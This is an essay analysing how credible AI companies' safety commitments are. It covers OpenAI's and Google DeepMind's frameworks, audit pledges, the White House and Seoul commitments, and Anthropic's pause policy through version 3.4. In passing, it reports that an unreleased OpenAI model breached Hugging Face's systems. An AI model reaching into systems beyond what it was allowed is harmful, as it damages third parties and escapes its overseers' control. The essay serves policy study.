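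Judgment can make a release policy safer, because tests can miss abilities that users later discover, and a mechanical rule would sometimes let a dangerous model through. OpenAI reports that it has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule this out, which is stricter than waiting for proof. But the same company defines the threshold, weighs the evidence and earns the revenue from the launch. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, an internal advisory group makes a recommendation and management decides, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*.

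The rule about release has the same weakness. OpenAI promises not to deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds an acceptable level without further safeguards that "sufficiently minimize risk". Suppose a model can automate some cyberattacks and OpenAI adds a filter that blocks 95% of harmful requests. A critic might think letting 5% through is far too much, but could not show that OpenAI had broken its promise, because the framework gives no figure. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 policy, concludes that it "isn't much of a commitment". It also criticizes OpenAI for not having worked out how to respond to Critical capabilities, and raises particular concern about the thresholds for cyberattacks.

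That gap began to matter in August 2026. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that an unreleased OpenAI model had breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Separately, OpenAI determined on 7 August that another model, Astra, might have reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. The 2025 framework calls for OpenAI to halt further development at that level until it has specified adequate safeguards.

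According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company responded by pausing one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks and putting its largest planned training run on hold. It stopped many tasks involving Astra until they could meet new security standards, but continued some training and testing under those standards. It also announced that it would change the framework.

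OpenAI says this involved "great cost and delays", and estimates that its new monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the activity being monitored. This shows that a threshold can be followed by real sacrifices, although after a breach of another company's systems OpenAI had plenty of reason to slow down anyway. It is harder to judge whether OpenAI did what the framework required. Continuing some of the training was allowed only if the new security rules amounted to the Critical safeguards, which the framework had left unspecified. Only OpenAI was entitled to decide whether they did, and it was rewriting the framework at the time. Its *Deployment safety* page now lists a system card for GPT-6 Astra among its published assessments.

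A competitor's actions can also give a company a way out of its commitments. In *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI said it might adjust its requirements if another leading developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of this clause, but OpenAI attached conditions to it. The company would first confirm that the risks had changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and satisfy itself that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its own safeguards more protective than the competitor's.

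The public acknowledgement is valuable because it lets outsiders see a relaxation and object to it. The condition about staying more protective is weaker than it sounds, because if a careless competitor had almost no safeguards, OpenAI could remove most of its own and still meet the condition, provided it judged that the overall risk had hardly risen. The least careful developer in the industry, which may have promised nothing itself, could therefore loosen the promises of all the others.

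Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework gives the company more room to back out than OpenAI's clause, which applies only after a competitor releases something dangerous. The framework defines "critical capability levels" at which a model could cause severe harm without further safeguards, and an internal body reviews the safety case before general release. In the September 2025 version, however, Google DeepMind presents some safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry, and its own adoption of the framework's protocols may depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones. To justify backing out, it could point to any important developer without a comparable policy, and there was at least one on the day it published the framework.

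Both companies have a reasonable argument for these clauses. A safeguard at one developer does little good if users can get the same dangerous help from another, and a promise that would be ruinous to keep is not very believable. Anthropic dropped a commitment to pause unilaterally in February 2026, partly for similar reasons. But these clauses make a promise least likely to hold when competitors are careless, which is when customers and governments most need it.

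### Who chooses the auditor, and what happens next

An outside audit could supply the independent judgment that release policies lack. Brundage argues in *Finding Ways to Credibly Signal the Benignness of AI Development and Deployment* that, without evidence, outsiders may be right to doubt that a developer's claims are true or will stay true. How much evidence an audit provides depends on its terms, and developers' pledges usually leave most of them unspecified.

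The developer normally picks the auditor. An auditor that depends on the developer for access or for its next contract has a reason to soften its criticism, even if nobody asks it to. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* doesn't promise an auditor for every model. It lists third-party evaluations among the evidence OpenAI may consider, and the justification for accepting a model's risks draws on recommendations from outside experts "as available and appropriate". That wording would allow OpenAI to release a model that no outsider had examined. OpenAI's August 2026 statement that it intends to involve external organisations is even vaguer and names no organisation or date.

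How much access testers get matters just as much. *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, a forum post about an Anthropic release in 2024, inferred that the UK's AI Safety Institute had received only shallow access before launch. Anthropic's document described an internal technique for getting the model to answer questions it would normally refuse, but didn't indicate that the institute had been able to use it. If its access was shallow, the institute could have missed abilities that determined users would find later. It also tested a "near-final" model, which may have differed from the one customers got.

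It also matters who sees the results. According to OpenAI's *o1 System Card* (2024), the American and British institutes both tested a version of the o1 model before its release, but OpenAI did not include their evaluations in the card. Readers of the card therefore learned that government experts had examined the model, which sounds reassuring, but not what they had found. There can be good reasons to withhold details, since a full account of how a model helps with cyberattacks would be useful to attackers, but an auditor could still publish its overall conclusion.

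Publication would also give the developer more reason to keep its promise. In the earlier example, a 25% chance of a $300 million penalty meant an expected penalty of $75 million, less than the $100 million the developer could gain by breaking the promise. If the auditor may publish its conclusion without the developer's permission, the chance of punishment might rise to 80%, and the expected penalty to $240 million. The promise would then be believable without any increase in the penalty itself.

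A developer that has promised only to commission an audit can release the model without breaking its word, even if the audit report is public and damning. Some developers do act on bad findings. The University of Maryland's *The Deferral Trap* describes how, in April 2026, Anthropic published a 244-page system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had decided not to release to the public because of its hacking abilities. Anthropic gave selected partners access so that they could strengthen their defences. The decision was costly and the disclosure was detailed, but Anthropic made the decision itself, so it is weak evidence of what the company would do if an outside auditor objected to a model that its own staff considered safe.

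A pledge could settle this in advance by stating that the model will not go on sale until the auditor withdraws its objection or a named third party overrules it. Developers may resist giving an outsider a veto over a product worth billions of dollars. Governments could hold that power instead. The Center for American Progress has proposed that the executive branch be able to restrict a model temporarily, subject to disclosure and court review. A developer would then have much more to lose from a bad audit, but the penalty would come from the government rather than the pledge.

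### A promise between armed forces

Governments have made similar commitments about their own use of AI. The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in February 2023, at a summit in The Hague. More than 50 states have endorsed the declaration, which is not legally binding. They agree, among other things, to review whether new systems comply with international law, to have senior officials oversee the most consequential uses, to test systems throughout their life cycles, and to be able to switch them off if they behave in unintended ways.

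Its language leaves much to each government's judgment. For example, it says personnel should exercise "appropriate care", and a government could nearly always argue that its care had been appropriate. The first version contained a clearer promise to keep humans in control of decisions about using nuclear weapons. The November 2023 version, which states went on to endorse, omits that promise. Even that promise would have been hard to check, and Brundage uses a pledge to keep AI out of nuclear command as an example of one that outsiders might reasonably doubt.

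Suppose an endorsing state fields a targeting system without the legal review it promised. The officials who skipped the review know, and perhaps a few contractors. Other governments can't inspect the software or the paperwork, which are almost certainly secret. If the system later helps to kill civilians, outsiders will struggle to tell whether the cause was the software, bad intelligence or a commander's decision, let alone whether a lawyer ever reviewed the system. The breach would most likely come out through a leak or a parliamentary inquiry.

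Punishment is also doubtful. The declaration creates no inspectors, court or sanctions. Most of the governments that could complain are allies of the United States and depend on it for their defence. China and Russia have not endorsed the declaration, and few people would take their complaints at face value. The Netherlands launched an expert commission, GC REAIM, at the 2023 summit. The commission later published *Responsible by Design* (2025), but it can only advise governments.

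That leaves domestic audiences to penalize a broken promise. In the United States, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) contrasts the Department of War, whose secretary has called for adopting AI at "wartime speed", with a Congress that is moving much more slowly. It proposes a law that sets a minimum level of human involvement in the use of lethal force, which suggests that existing political promises are not enough to restrain the department. The declaration is a very weak way for the United States to tie its hands, though it may still be useful because it gives armed forces a common list of good practices and gives critics something to quote.

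| Commitment | Clear trigger? | Who could notice a breach | Who could punish it | Likely size of the penalty | Way out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's 2018 principles | For dedicated weapons, but not for general-purpose products | Employees | Employees, some customers | Substantial in 2018, apparently small by 2025 | Google rewrote the list |
| OpenAI's frameworks | Detailed thresholds, applied by OpenAI's own judgment | Staff, and outside testers in part | Staff, customers, regulators | Uncertain, larger where the law applies | Revision, or a competitor's risky release |
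| Google DeepMind's framework | Capability levels, assessed internally | Staff, and outside testers in part | Staff, customers, regulators | Uncertain, larger where the law applies | Revision, or competitors without similar policies |
| Typical audit pledge | Whether an audit took place, but seldom how thorough it was | The auditor, if it may publish | Customers, investors | Small if the developer may ignore the findings | A friendlier auditor, narrower access |
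| Political Declaration | Few clear tests | Officials, leakers | Allies, legislatures | Mostly embarrassment | None needed, since it isn't binding |

### Judging the developer as well as the promise

If so few commitments meet the conditions, observers may be wrong to concentrate on commitments. Rosenstock (2023) argues in *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* that they should ask how trustworthy a developer is more generally. Everybody would like the benefits of a promise without the burden of keeping it, so an observer who studies only promises is looking where developers have most reason to mislead. Observers may also lack the power to demand good promises, and AI work is often too complex for them to tell whether a developer has kept one.

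Rosenstock instead treats everything a developer visibly does as a possible signal, including things the developer never meant as one. A useful signal is hard to fake. When a gazelle sees a predator, it may leap high, which a slow gazelle can't do convincingly. A harmless frog, by contrast, can evolve the bright colours of a poisonous one. A page of ethical principles is more like the frog's colours. Even if the people who wrote it are entirely sincere, it may be useless for predicting what the company will do, because they don't control the company's incentives.

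In CSET's account, the launch of ChatGPT influenced how people judged OpenAI's attitude to safety more than the GPT-4 system card did, although only the system card was a deliberate signal. Similarly, the agreements that OpenAI asked departing employees to sign, which Hetzner describes, were probably more informative than a paragraph about openness. An employee who broke the agreement by criticising the company could lose shares already earned. Altman said that OpenAI had never taken anyone's shares back and that the clause should not have been there. While it was in force, the clause still discouraged some of the people most likely to know about a broken promise from talking about it.

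Rosenstock draws on the philosopher Karen Jones to define trustworthiness. On this view, a developer deserves a customer's trust if it is competent, understands that the customer is relying on it, and treats that reliance as a strong reason to act as the customer expects. Outsiders can find evidence of the first two, for instance in the developer's past performance. The third concerns how the developer reasons, and Rosenstock accepts that nobody can observe intentions directly.

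Broader signals can also lose their value once people start to reward them. Rosenstock cites Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. If investors began to favour developers that delay their models, as Anthropic did in 2022, other companies would soon describe ordinary delays as restraint. Developers can also mislead without lying, by publicising a good result on one safety test and not mentioning a bad result on a related one. Using many signals makes this harder, but it also makes it easier for observers to pick the evidence that suits their existing opinions.

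A judgment about character helps a customer screen developers, but unlike a good commitment, it does not bind them. Someone who had studied Google closely in 2018 could have concluded, perhaps correctly, that its leaders did not want to build weapons. That would have been little help in predicting what Google would do in 2025, when larger contracts were on offer and its competitors were already taking them.

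## How far AI companies have kept their promises

Most AI commitments are loosely worded and carry little penalty if broken, but companies may keep them anyway. Since 2023, researchers and campaigners have compared several sets of promises with what the companies did afterwards.

### The White House commitments

In July 2023, seven AI companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, with no penalty for breaking them. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. They promised to attack their own models in search of dangerous behaviour (red-teaming), share information about risks, reward outsiders who report flaws, and protect model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. The other four commitments covered watermarks for AI-generated sound and images, public reports on new models, research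 on risks to society, and work on problems such as cancer and climate change.

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored all 16 companies on 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the commitments. Two of the researchers scored every company, using only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. The two agreed on 76% of the 480 scores at first, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion.

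The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, or 25 of the 30 indicators, ahead of Anthropic at 80% and Google at 77%. Apple came last with 13%. The average hides large differences between one part of the promise and another:

| Part of the commitments | Companies with enough public evidence, out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Report what their models can do | 16 |
| Join a forum for sharing information | 16 |
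| Share information with other companies | 9 |
| Join a forum that shares information about risks | 7 |
| Share information with the government | 2 |
| Red-team for every risk listed | 2 |
| Run a programme to detect insider threats | 1 |
| Help citizens understand AI | 0 |

Companies did best on promises that required little of them or helped them sell something. For example, a report on what a model can do also advertises the model. All 16 companies got the point for joining a forum because they belonged to a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute, but only OpenAI and Anthropic had agreements that let the institute test their models directly.

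Security of model weights had the lowest average of the eight commitments, at 17%. Eleven companies scored zero, and none met all three indicators. The commitment was a poor fit for some of them, since several signatories mostly don't develop models, and Meta was giving away the weights of its main models at the time. The 92% average for watermarking, by contrast, overstates how well companies did, because many got full marks without making any audio or images that would need a watermark. The eight that did make them averaged 84%.

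The seven companies that signed in July 2023 scored 69% on average, compared with 45% for the eight that signed in September. Both groups had more than 15 months to act before the researchers scored them, so the extra two months probably don't explain the gap. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business already fitted the commitments better, which would mean the gap comes from which companies chose to sign first rather than from any effect of signing.

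Six of the first seven companies to sign also belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that publishes guidance on meeting commitments like these, and they had the six highest scores. The seventh, Inflection, scored only 37%, but it isn't a fair comparison because Microsoft had hired most of its staff in March 2024. The early signers may have done well mainly because most of them were large, leading developers.

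### When silence counts as failure

Wang and colleagues gave a company a zero whenever they could not find enough public evidence that it had kept a promise, so a zero in this study does not mean that the promise was broken. Only the commitment on public reporting obliged companies to publish anything. Suppose ten companies all run programmes to catch employees who might steal model weights, but only one says so publicly. The group would score 10% on a promise that every company had kept. The problem is worst for security, because describing the defences in detail could help a thief.

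The method also gives some companies higher scores than they deserve. It excludes leaks and press reports, and a company gets credit for a constructive step even if its other conduct contradicts that step. Meta, for example, got the point for protecting children because it works with two child-protection organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

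OpenAI got full marks for red-teaming. Yet *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, a 2024 Transformer article, cites a Washington Post report that OpenAI rushed its internal tests of GPT-4o into one week. An OpenAI whistleblower told the Post that staff planned the launch party before they knew whether the model was safe to launch. Transformer also found that OpenAI's scheme for rewarding people who report flaws excluded flaws in the models themselves. Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher interviewed for the article, thought the commitment was worded so vaguely that even a scheme like this arguably met it.

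The true rate of compliance could be higher or lower than 53%. The figure is better understood as the share of promises for which outsiders can find evidence of compliance. Customers may be unable to tell a broken promise from one kept in private.

### The election accord

In February 2024, 27 technology companies signed an accord on deceptive AI content about elections at a security conference in Munich. They promised, among other things, to detect and label such content, to teach the public about it, and to be open about their progress. *Tech Companies Pledged to Protect Elections from AI* (2025), from the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, reviewed how they had done after a year. The companies had three chances to report: a letter from Mark Warner, then chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee; the accord's website; and a request from the Brennan Center.

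About 85% of the companies responded to Senator Warner, but fewer than half responded through the website, and only 12 answered the Brennan Center. Companies may have found a senator harder to ignore. Across the three opportunities to respond, the companies addressed an average of 66% of the eight commitments. Only Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, TikTok, ElevenLabs and LG AI Research responded all three times.

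Brennan Center's *How Tech Companies Performed on Their Promises to Protect Elections from AI* (2025) took every company's claims at face value, so it measures how well companies described their work. It again counted missing reports against them, and its methods appendix attributes 65.5% of the "not met" ratings to these. A company could also get two ratings for the same promise. For public education, Google got "partially met" based on a vague sentence on the accord's website, and "met" based on its letter to Warner, which mentioned €25 million for media literacy.

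Some replies had little to do with the accord. Amazon (2025) wrote to the Brennan Center about encryption, red-teaming and watermarks, without mentioning elections. Nobody could fine it for that or expel it from the accord. The companies got good publicity when they signed, before they had to do anything, and those that never reported back kept it.

### A promise with a deadline

The promise companies made at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024 is much easier to check. Sixteen companies agreed to publish a safety framework, a policy like OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, before the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. Anyone can see whether a company met that deadline. More companies joined later, and the British government added them to its official list, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

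By December 2025, 12 of the 20 signatories had published a framework, including ten of the original 16, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. An older METR list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, names six companies with no framework, including Mistral, Inflection and Zhipu. It also lists two others, IBM and Samsung, that had published something less than the promise required.

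The best evidence that one of these promises changed what companies did comes from the Seoul summit. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published frameworks before the summit, so the promise to publish one required nothing new of them. But Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI all published theirs in early February 2025, just before the deadline or on it. They might have published eventually anyway, perhaps to prepare for European law, but it is unlikely that all four would have finished that week by chance.

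The promise required more than publishing a document. The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, judged that most of the original signatories, including Meta and xAI, had failed to meet every part of it. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored 12 frameworks against 65 criteria and gave them low marks. Many commitments were so vague that the researchers found it hard to predict what a company would do, or to tell afterwards whether it had kept its word. A company can publish such a vague framework to meet a deadline without restricting itself.

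Missing the deadline doesn't seem to have hurt Mistral much. Seven months later, the French company raised €1.7 billion at a valuation of almost €12 billion. Mistral still had no framework in mid-2026, and neither did Zhipu, by then called Z.ai.

### Grades for safety

Those last two findings come from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July. Seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using public evidence up to 3 June and a survey that five of the companies answered. Anthropic got a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, and Meta a D+. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud got a D-, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

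The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against extreme risks from AI, wants the index to create "reputational pressure to meet higher standards". If it does, a bad grade is a kind of audience cost. But the experts grade safety practices in general, and breaking a promise has no fixed effect on the grade. Z.ai, which promised at Seoul to publish a framework and never did, scored 0.88 out of 4.3 overall, while Alibaba Cloud, which never promised one, scored 0.87. Some reviewers gave companies without a framework a little credit for having signed commitments.

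The reviewers criticized Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta for weakening or dropping promises to pause if their models came close to certain danger thresholds, and one thought that Anthropic's change had undermined safety frameworks throughout the industry. But only OpenAI's overall grade fell from the previous edition. Meta's rose, and Anthropic still had the highest grade for its framework. These grades may fairly assess the companies' safety work as a whole, but they do little to deter a company from breaking a particular promise.

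How a company treats whistleblowers affects whether anyone will notice a breach. The reviewers judged that OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Alibaba treated whistleblowers in ways that did not match their own policies. They criticised Meta most sharply, for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement against a former employee. OpenAI's old exit agreements discouraged disclosure in the same way.

It is unclear how much the companies care about their grades. Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute, told Axios that the survey was already affecting internal discussions (*AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, 2026). But he has an obvious interest in saying so, and xAI ignored this survey after answering earlier ones. Mistral told Axios that the index penalises companies that release their models' weights and leave customers to add their own safety controls. Axios also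 pointed out that several of the reviewers are prominent advocates of stronger action on AI risk, which makes it easier for a company to dismiss a bad grade.

### OpenAI's 20% for superalignment

In July 2023, OpenAI announced a "superalignment" team to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. It said it was dedicating "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to the problem. The promise sounds precise, and keeping it would have meant giving up a lot of computing power, the resource AI companies most lack.

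*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites about six people familiar with the team's work, who said that the team received far less than the promised 20%, from an ordinary budget that OpenAI reviewed every quarter. Quartz, summarising the reports, added that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips. In May 2024, the team's two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned, and OpenAI dissolved the team less than a year after announcing it.

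Even so, it is hard to prove that OpenAI broke its word. One of Kahn's sources said that nobody had defined how to calculate the 20%. It could have meant 5% in each of four years, or almost nothing until the last year, which would give OpenAI until July 2027. The pledge also covered only computing power "secured to date", which fixed the amount in 2023. If OpenAI had 100 units of computing power then and 1,000 a few years later, the whole pledge would come to 2% of the new total. daily.dev's *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here’s what OpenAI actually spent* summarises a New Yorker investigation that put the team's share at 1–2%, but that figure is hard to compare with the pledge unless we know which total it refers to.

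OpenAI did not immediately respond to Quartz. In August 2024, Altman wrote on X that the company was committed to giving at least 20% of its computing resources to "safety efforts across the entire company". The original announcement was about controlling superintelligence, though it said other teams would contribute, whereas "safety efforts" could include filtering harmful requests to ChatGPT. This change made the promise much easier to keep, and OpenAI did not admit to making it.

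Staff imposed the clearest penalty. Leike complained publicly that the team had been "struggling for compute" and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and soon joined Anthropic. Fortune (2024) named eight more researchers who left after the two leaders, including John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder, who also went to Anthropic. Losing staff to a direct competitor was serious, but the broken promise was only one of several possible reasons they left. Sutskever had voted to dismiss Altman the previous November and, according to Goldman and Kahn (2024), seemed to disappear after Altman's return. Investors were untroubled, valuing OpenAI at $157 billion in October 2024, up from $86 billion early that year.

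### Google's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro

The dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro was about when Google published its safety report. Google released the model on 25 March 2025 and soon made it available to everyone who used its free Gemini app, but had not yet published a report. Three weeks after the release, it published a short document with little information about safety tests, followed by a fuller account on 28 April.

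That August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter, organised by the campaign group PauseAI, accusing Google of breaking the promises it had made at Seoul. Google had agreed to "provide public transparency" about how it assessed and managed risks, "except insofar as doing so would increase risk or divulge sensitive commercial information" to a degree out of proportion to the benefit. It had also agreed to explain how, if at all, outsiders such as governments took part in assessing its models. Google's April report mentioned outside testers but didn't name them.

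Google first defended itself in April by saying that the release was "experimental" and that it would publish a report when the model was generally available. In August it told Time magazine that it was fulfilling its commitments and that outside testers, including the UK AI Security Institute, had examined the model. But it had given the institute access only after the release.

The letter was right that users had the model for weeks before they could read how Google had tested it. It is less clear that Google broke its promise, because the Seoul text sets no deadline for publishing information about an individual model and doesn't define "release". Google's 2023 commitment to the White House, to publish reports on all significant new models, had no deadline either. The parliamentarians seem to have recognised these gaps, since they asked Google to treat a model as deployed once the public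 can use it, to set a timetable for its reports, and to name its testers. Those changes would have made any future breach much easier to prove.

Apart from bad publicity, the episode did Google no obvious harm. The Gemini app grew from about 400 million monthly users in May 2025 to 650 million by October. Google published a safety document on the day it launched its next major model, Gemini 3 Pro, in November. The complaint may have helped, but Google had since signed the European Union's code of practice for AI models, so the law is at least as likely an explanation.

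### Punishment and the missing comparison

Mistral's fundraising and OpenAI's departures only roughly indicate how much a company loses by breaking a promise, and the studies that cover many companies don't measure these losses. Wang and colleagues did not look at whether low scorers lost customers, and the Brennan Center did not follow up on the companies that never replied. A researcher could measure these losses for the Seoul deadline by comparing contracts, hiring and investment at the companies that missed it with those at similar companies that met it. With only 20 signatories, a small penalty would be hard to detect, but one big enough to deter a leading developer should be visible.

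The studies also provide little evidence of what companies would have done if they had promised nothing, a problem researchers also had with treaties. A company that met 16 of the 30 White House indicators after signing would score 53% whether it had already met all 16 before signing or none. Wang and colleagues asked their search tool for anything a company had done since the beginning of 2023, about six months before the first companies signed, so some of the evidence may be older than the promise. Google told the Brennan Center that its commitments built on work it had started in 2014.

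Wang and colleagues recommend that companies publish a report six months after making a commitment, partly to show what they did differently because of it. Companies would be tempted to exaggerate, so it would be safer for someone independent to score them on the day they sign, along with a few companies that refused to sign.

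## Anthropic's pause commitment, 2023 to 2026

Anthropic's promise to pause is a good case for studying what happens to a single promise as it becomes harder to keep, which studies that compare many companies can't show. The company has published every version of the policy that contained the promise, and several of its staff have argued about it publicly under their own names.

### A promise to stop

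Version 1.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (Anthropic, 2023) took effect on 19 September 2023. It sorted AI models into AI Safety Levels, loosely modelled on the US government's levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Anthropic put Claude 2, its leading model at the time, at level 2. A model would reach level 3 if it substantially raised the risk of a catastrophe, meaning something like thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, or if it showed early signs of being able to copy itself and operate without human help.

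Each level came with its own safeguards. Anthropic would not train a level 3 model until its security was good enough that criminals and terrorists were unlikely to steal the weights. It would not deploy one until expert red-teamers had tried and failed to get seriously dangerous help from it. If Anthropic became able to build models before it could meet these conditions, it would "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models".

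Anthropic committed to testing for dangerous abilities every three months, and whenever "effective compute" (a measure that counts better training methods as well as more computing power) had grown fourfold. It designed the tests to trigger a warning while effective compute could still grow sixfold before a model became truly dangerous. If a model triggered the warning before the safeguards were ready, Anthropic would stop training and investigate. After a false alarm, it could resume only once it had written new tests and updated the policy. If the model had already passed the next level, staff would lock down its weights and consider deleting them.

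Anthropic also promised to "manage our plans and finances to support a pause". Such preparations would make its promise to pause more believable, just as having a testing laboratory makes a promise of audits more believable. But Anthropic was a private company, and outsiders had little way of checking whether it had prepared.

Competition was not supposed to excuse Anthropic from its commitment to pause. In a footnote on how to measure risk, Anthropic wrote that if other companies' models posed a catastrophic risk, that did not make it "acceptable for ours to". The escape clause covered only "a situation of extreme emergency", such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. Even then, Anthropic would consult governments and explain its decision publicly as far as it could.

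The board could also change the policy through the ordinary process, by approving a new version after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that Anthropic had set up to help govern the company. Anthropic expected most changes to be "incremental".

Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a response to the British government, described the policy as one the company was "unilaterally adopting" and called the pause perhaps the policy's "most notable aspect". A reader could reasonably have concluded that Anthropic would pause even if nobody else did.

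### A wider way out

Anthropic published version 2.0 in October 2024. *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) describes the new policy as more flexible but stresses that it keeps the commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. But the escape clause became much wider. In versions 2.0 and 2.1, Anthropic might lower its requirements if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards, because "the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small". Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall risk, including the risk from its own models, and press the US government to regulate.

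Anthropic could now relax its pause commitment because of a careless competitor, whereas previously this had required something like a rogue state and an imminent catastrophe. Anthropic put this change in a footnote and left the promise at the front of the document.

In version 2.1, Anthropic still promised to pause training any model at least as capable as one that needed level 3 security, until that security was in place. It could also use temporary safeguards if they gave the same level of assurance.

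Anthropic had meanwhile broken some of the policy's smaller rules. In October 2024, it reported that it had finished one round of tests three days late, that some tests lacked basic techniques for bringing out a model's full ability, and that it had not designed the tests in one area to establish the sixfold buffer. Outsiders would probably never have discovered most of this, so the disclosure counts in Anthropic's favour. But Anthropic also relaxed rules it had broken, extending the testing interval from three months to six and dropping the fixed buffer. It argued that frequent deadlines led to rushed tests and that nobody could yet measure the buffer reliably.

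Anthropic made a more awkward change in May 2025, the month it first activated its level 3 safeguards. Until then, its security standard had covered all insiders except highly sophisticated ones working for a foreign state. Version 2.2 also excluded sophisticated insiders acting on their own. This made Anthropic's promise easier to keep just as it came due, though perhaps no fast-growing AI company could have met the stricter standard.

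### Version 3.0

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy almost entirely. Version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Its own plans include keeping its level 3 protections against people who want help making chemical or biological weapons. The industry recommendations are more demanding, and Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". For AI that can automate much of AI research, for example, they call for a strong argument that even the most powerful governments could not cause a catastrophe by stealing the model.

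Two new kinds of document partly replace the old promise. A Frontier Safety Roadmap lists public safety goals, which Anthropic says are not "hard commitments". Risk Reports, due every three to six months, explain how dangerous Anthropic thinks its models are and why it is going ahead with them. They also cover some models that only its own staff use. Anthropic must have an outsider review a report only if the report covers extremely capable models and leaves out important information, although the company says it is working towards regular reviews.

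An appendix keeps a weaker form of the pause. Anthropic will delay development if it has or will soon have an extremely capable model and there is clear evidence that no competitor is close behind. It will also delay if every competitor at that level has strong safeguards and Anthropic's are weaker. Neither condition applies if Anthropic is level with two competitors and one of them lacks strong safeguards.

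| Version | Took effect | When Anthropic would pause or delay | What could release it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 2023 | Safeguards lag behind capabilities | An extreme emergency, such as a rogue state's reckless development |
| 2.0 | October 2024 | Broadly the same | A competitor passing a threshold, or about to, without equivalent safeguards |
| 3.0 | February 2026 | Anthropic is clearly ahead, or all close competitors have strong safeguards | One careless competitor close behind |

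*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a blog post by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, describes this as a change of starting point. Anthropic used to start with strict requirements that it might lower if competitors were careless, but now starts with looser ones that it will tighten if competitors are careful or it has a clear lead.

Anthropic has since made several smaller revisions. Version 3.1, published in April 2026, clarified that Anthropic remains free to pause whenever it thinks that is appropriate. Any company has that freedom, and stating it gives outsiders nothing to hold Anthropic to. Version 3.2 is more useful because it lets the Long-Term Benefit Trust request outside reviews of Risk Reports and approve the reviewers. Version 3.3 mainly revised the threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026),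 which took effect on 8 July, still contains the sentence declining to commit unilaterally.

### The case against pausing alone

Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the rewrite. It had found it much harder than expected to tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. The American government had become more interested in competitiveness than in safety. And some safeguards for more capable models looked impossible for one company to achieve. Anthropic cited a RAND report which found that no company could yet meet the highest security standard for model weights, and that doing so would probably require help from national security agencies.

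Anthropic argued that if it stopped under these conditions, the developers with the weakest safeguards would set the pace. It also argued that it would lose its ability to study the most advanced models and to influence how others handled them. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told *Time* that stopping "wouldn't actually help anyone".

Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, doubted that a pause would even serve as a warning. He had helped devise policies of this kind before joining Anthropic, and hoped they would lead to regulation more than to voluntary pauses. He expected a long period in which Anthropic could neither show that its models were safe nor convince others that they were dangerous. He thought that pausing during that period would make Anthropic look alarmist and might make it easier for its competitors to raise money and hire.

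Biological weapons are an example of a risk for which the evidence can be inconclusive. Anthropic's models pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can no longer make a strong case that the risk is low. But a model that answers questions well may still be of little use to a novice in a laboratory. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to test this, and the results were ambiguous. More capable models are also available by the time such a trial ends.

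This argument is strongest if Anthropic's competitors would keep going during an Anthropic pause and Anthropic is more careful than they are. The first condition is plausible, but the second is harder to judge, because a company that stays in the race to do safety research also speeds up the race, and most of the people weighing those effects work for the company.

### A reason not to find danger

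Karnofsky also thought that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason to misjudge its own models. Declaring that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds could have forced the company to stop for a long time, so it was under great pressure to conclude that the model had not.

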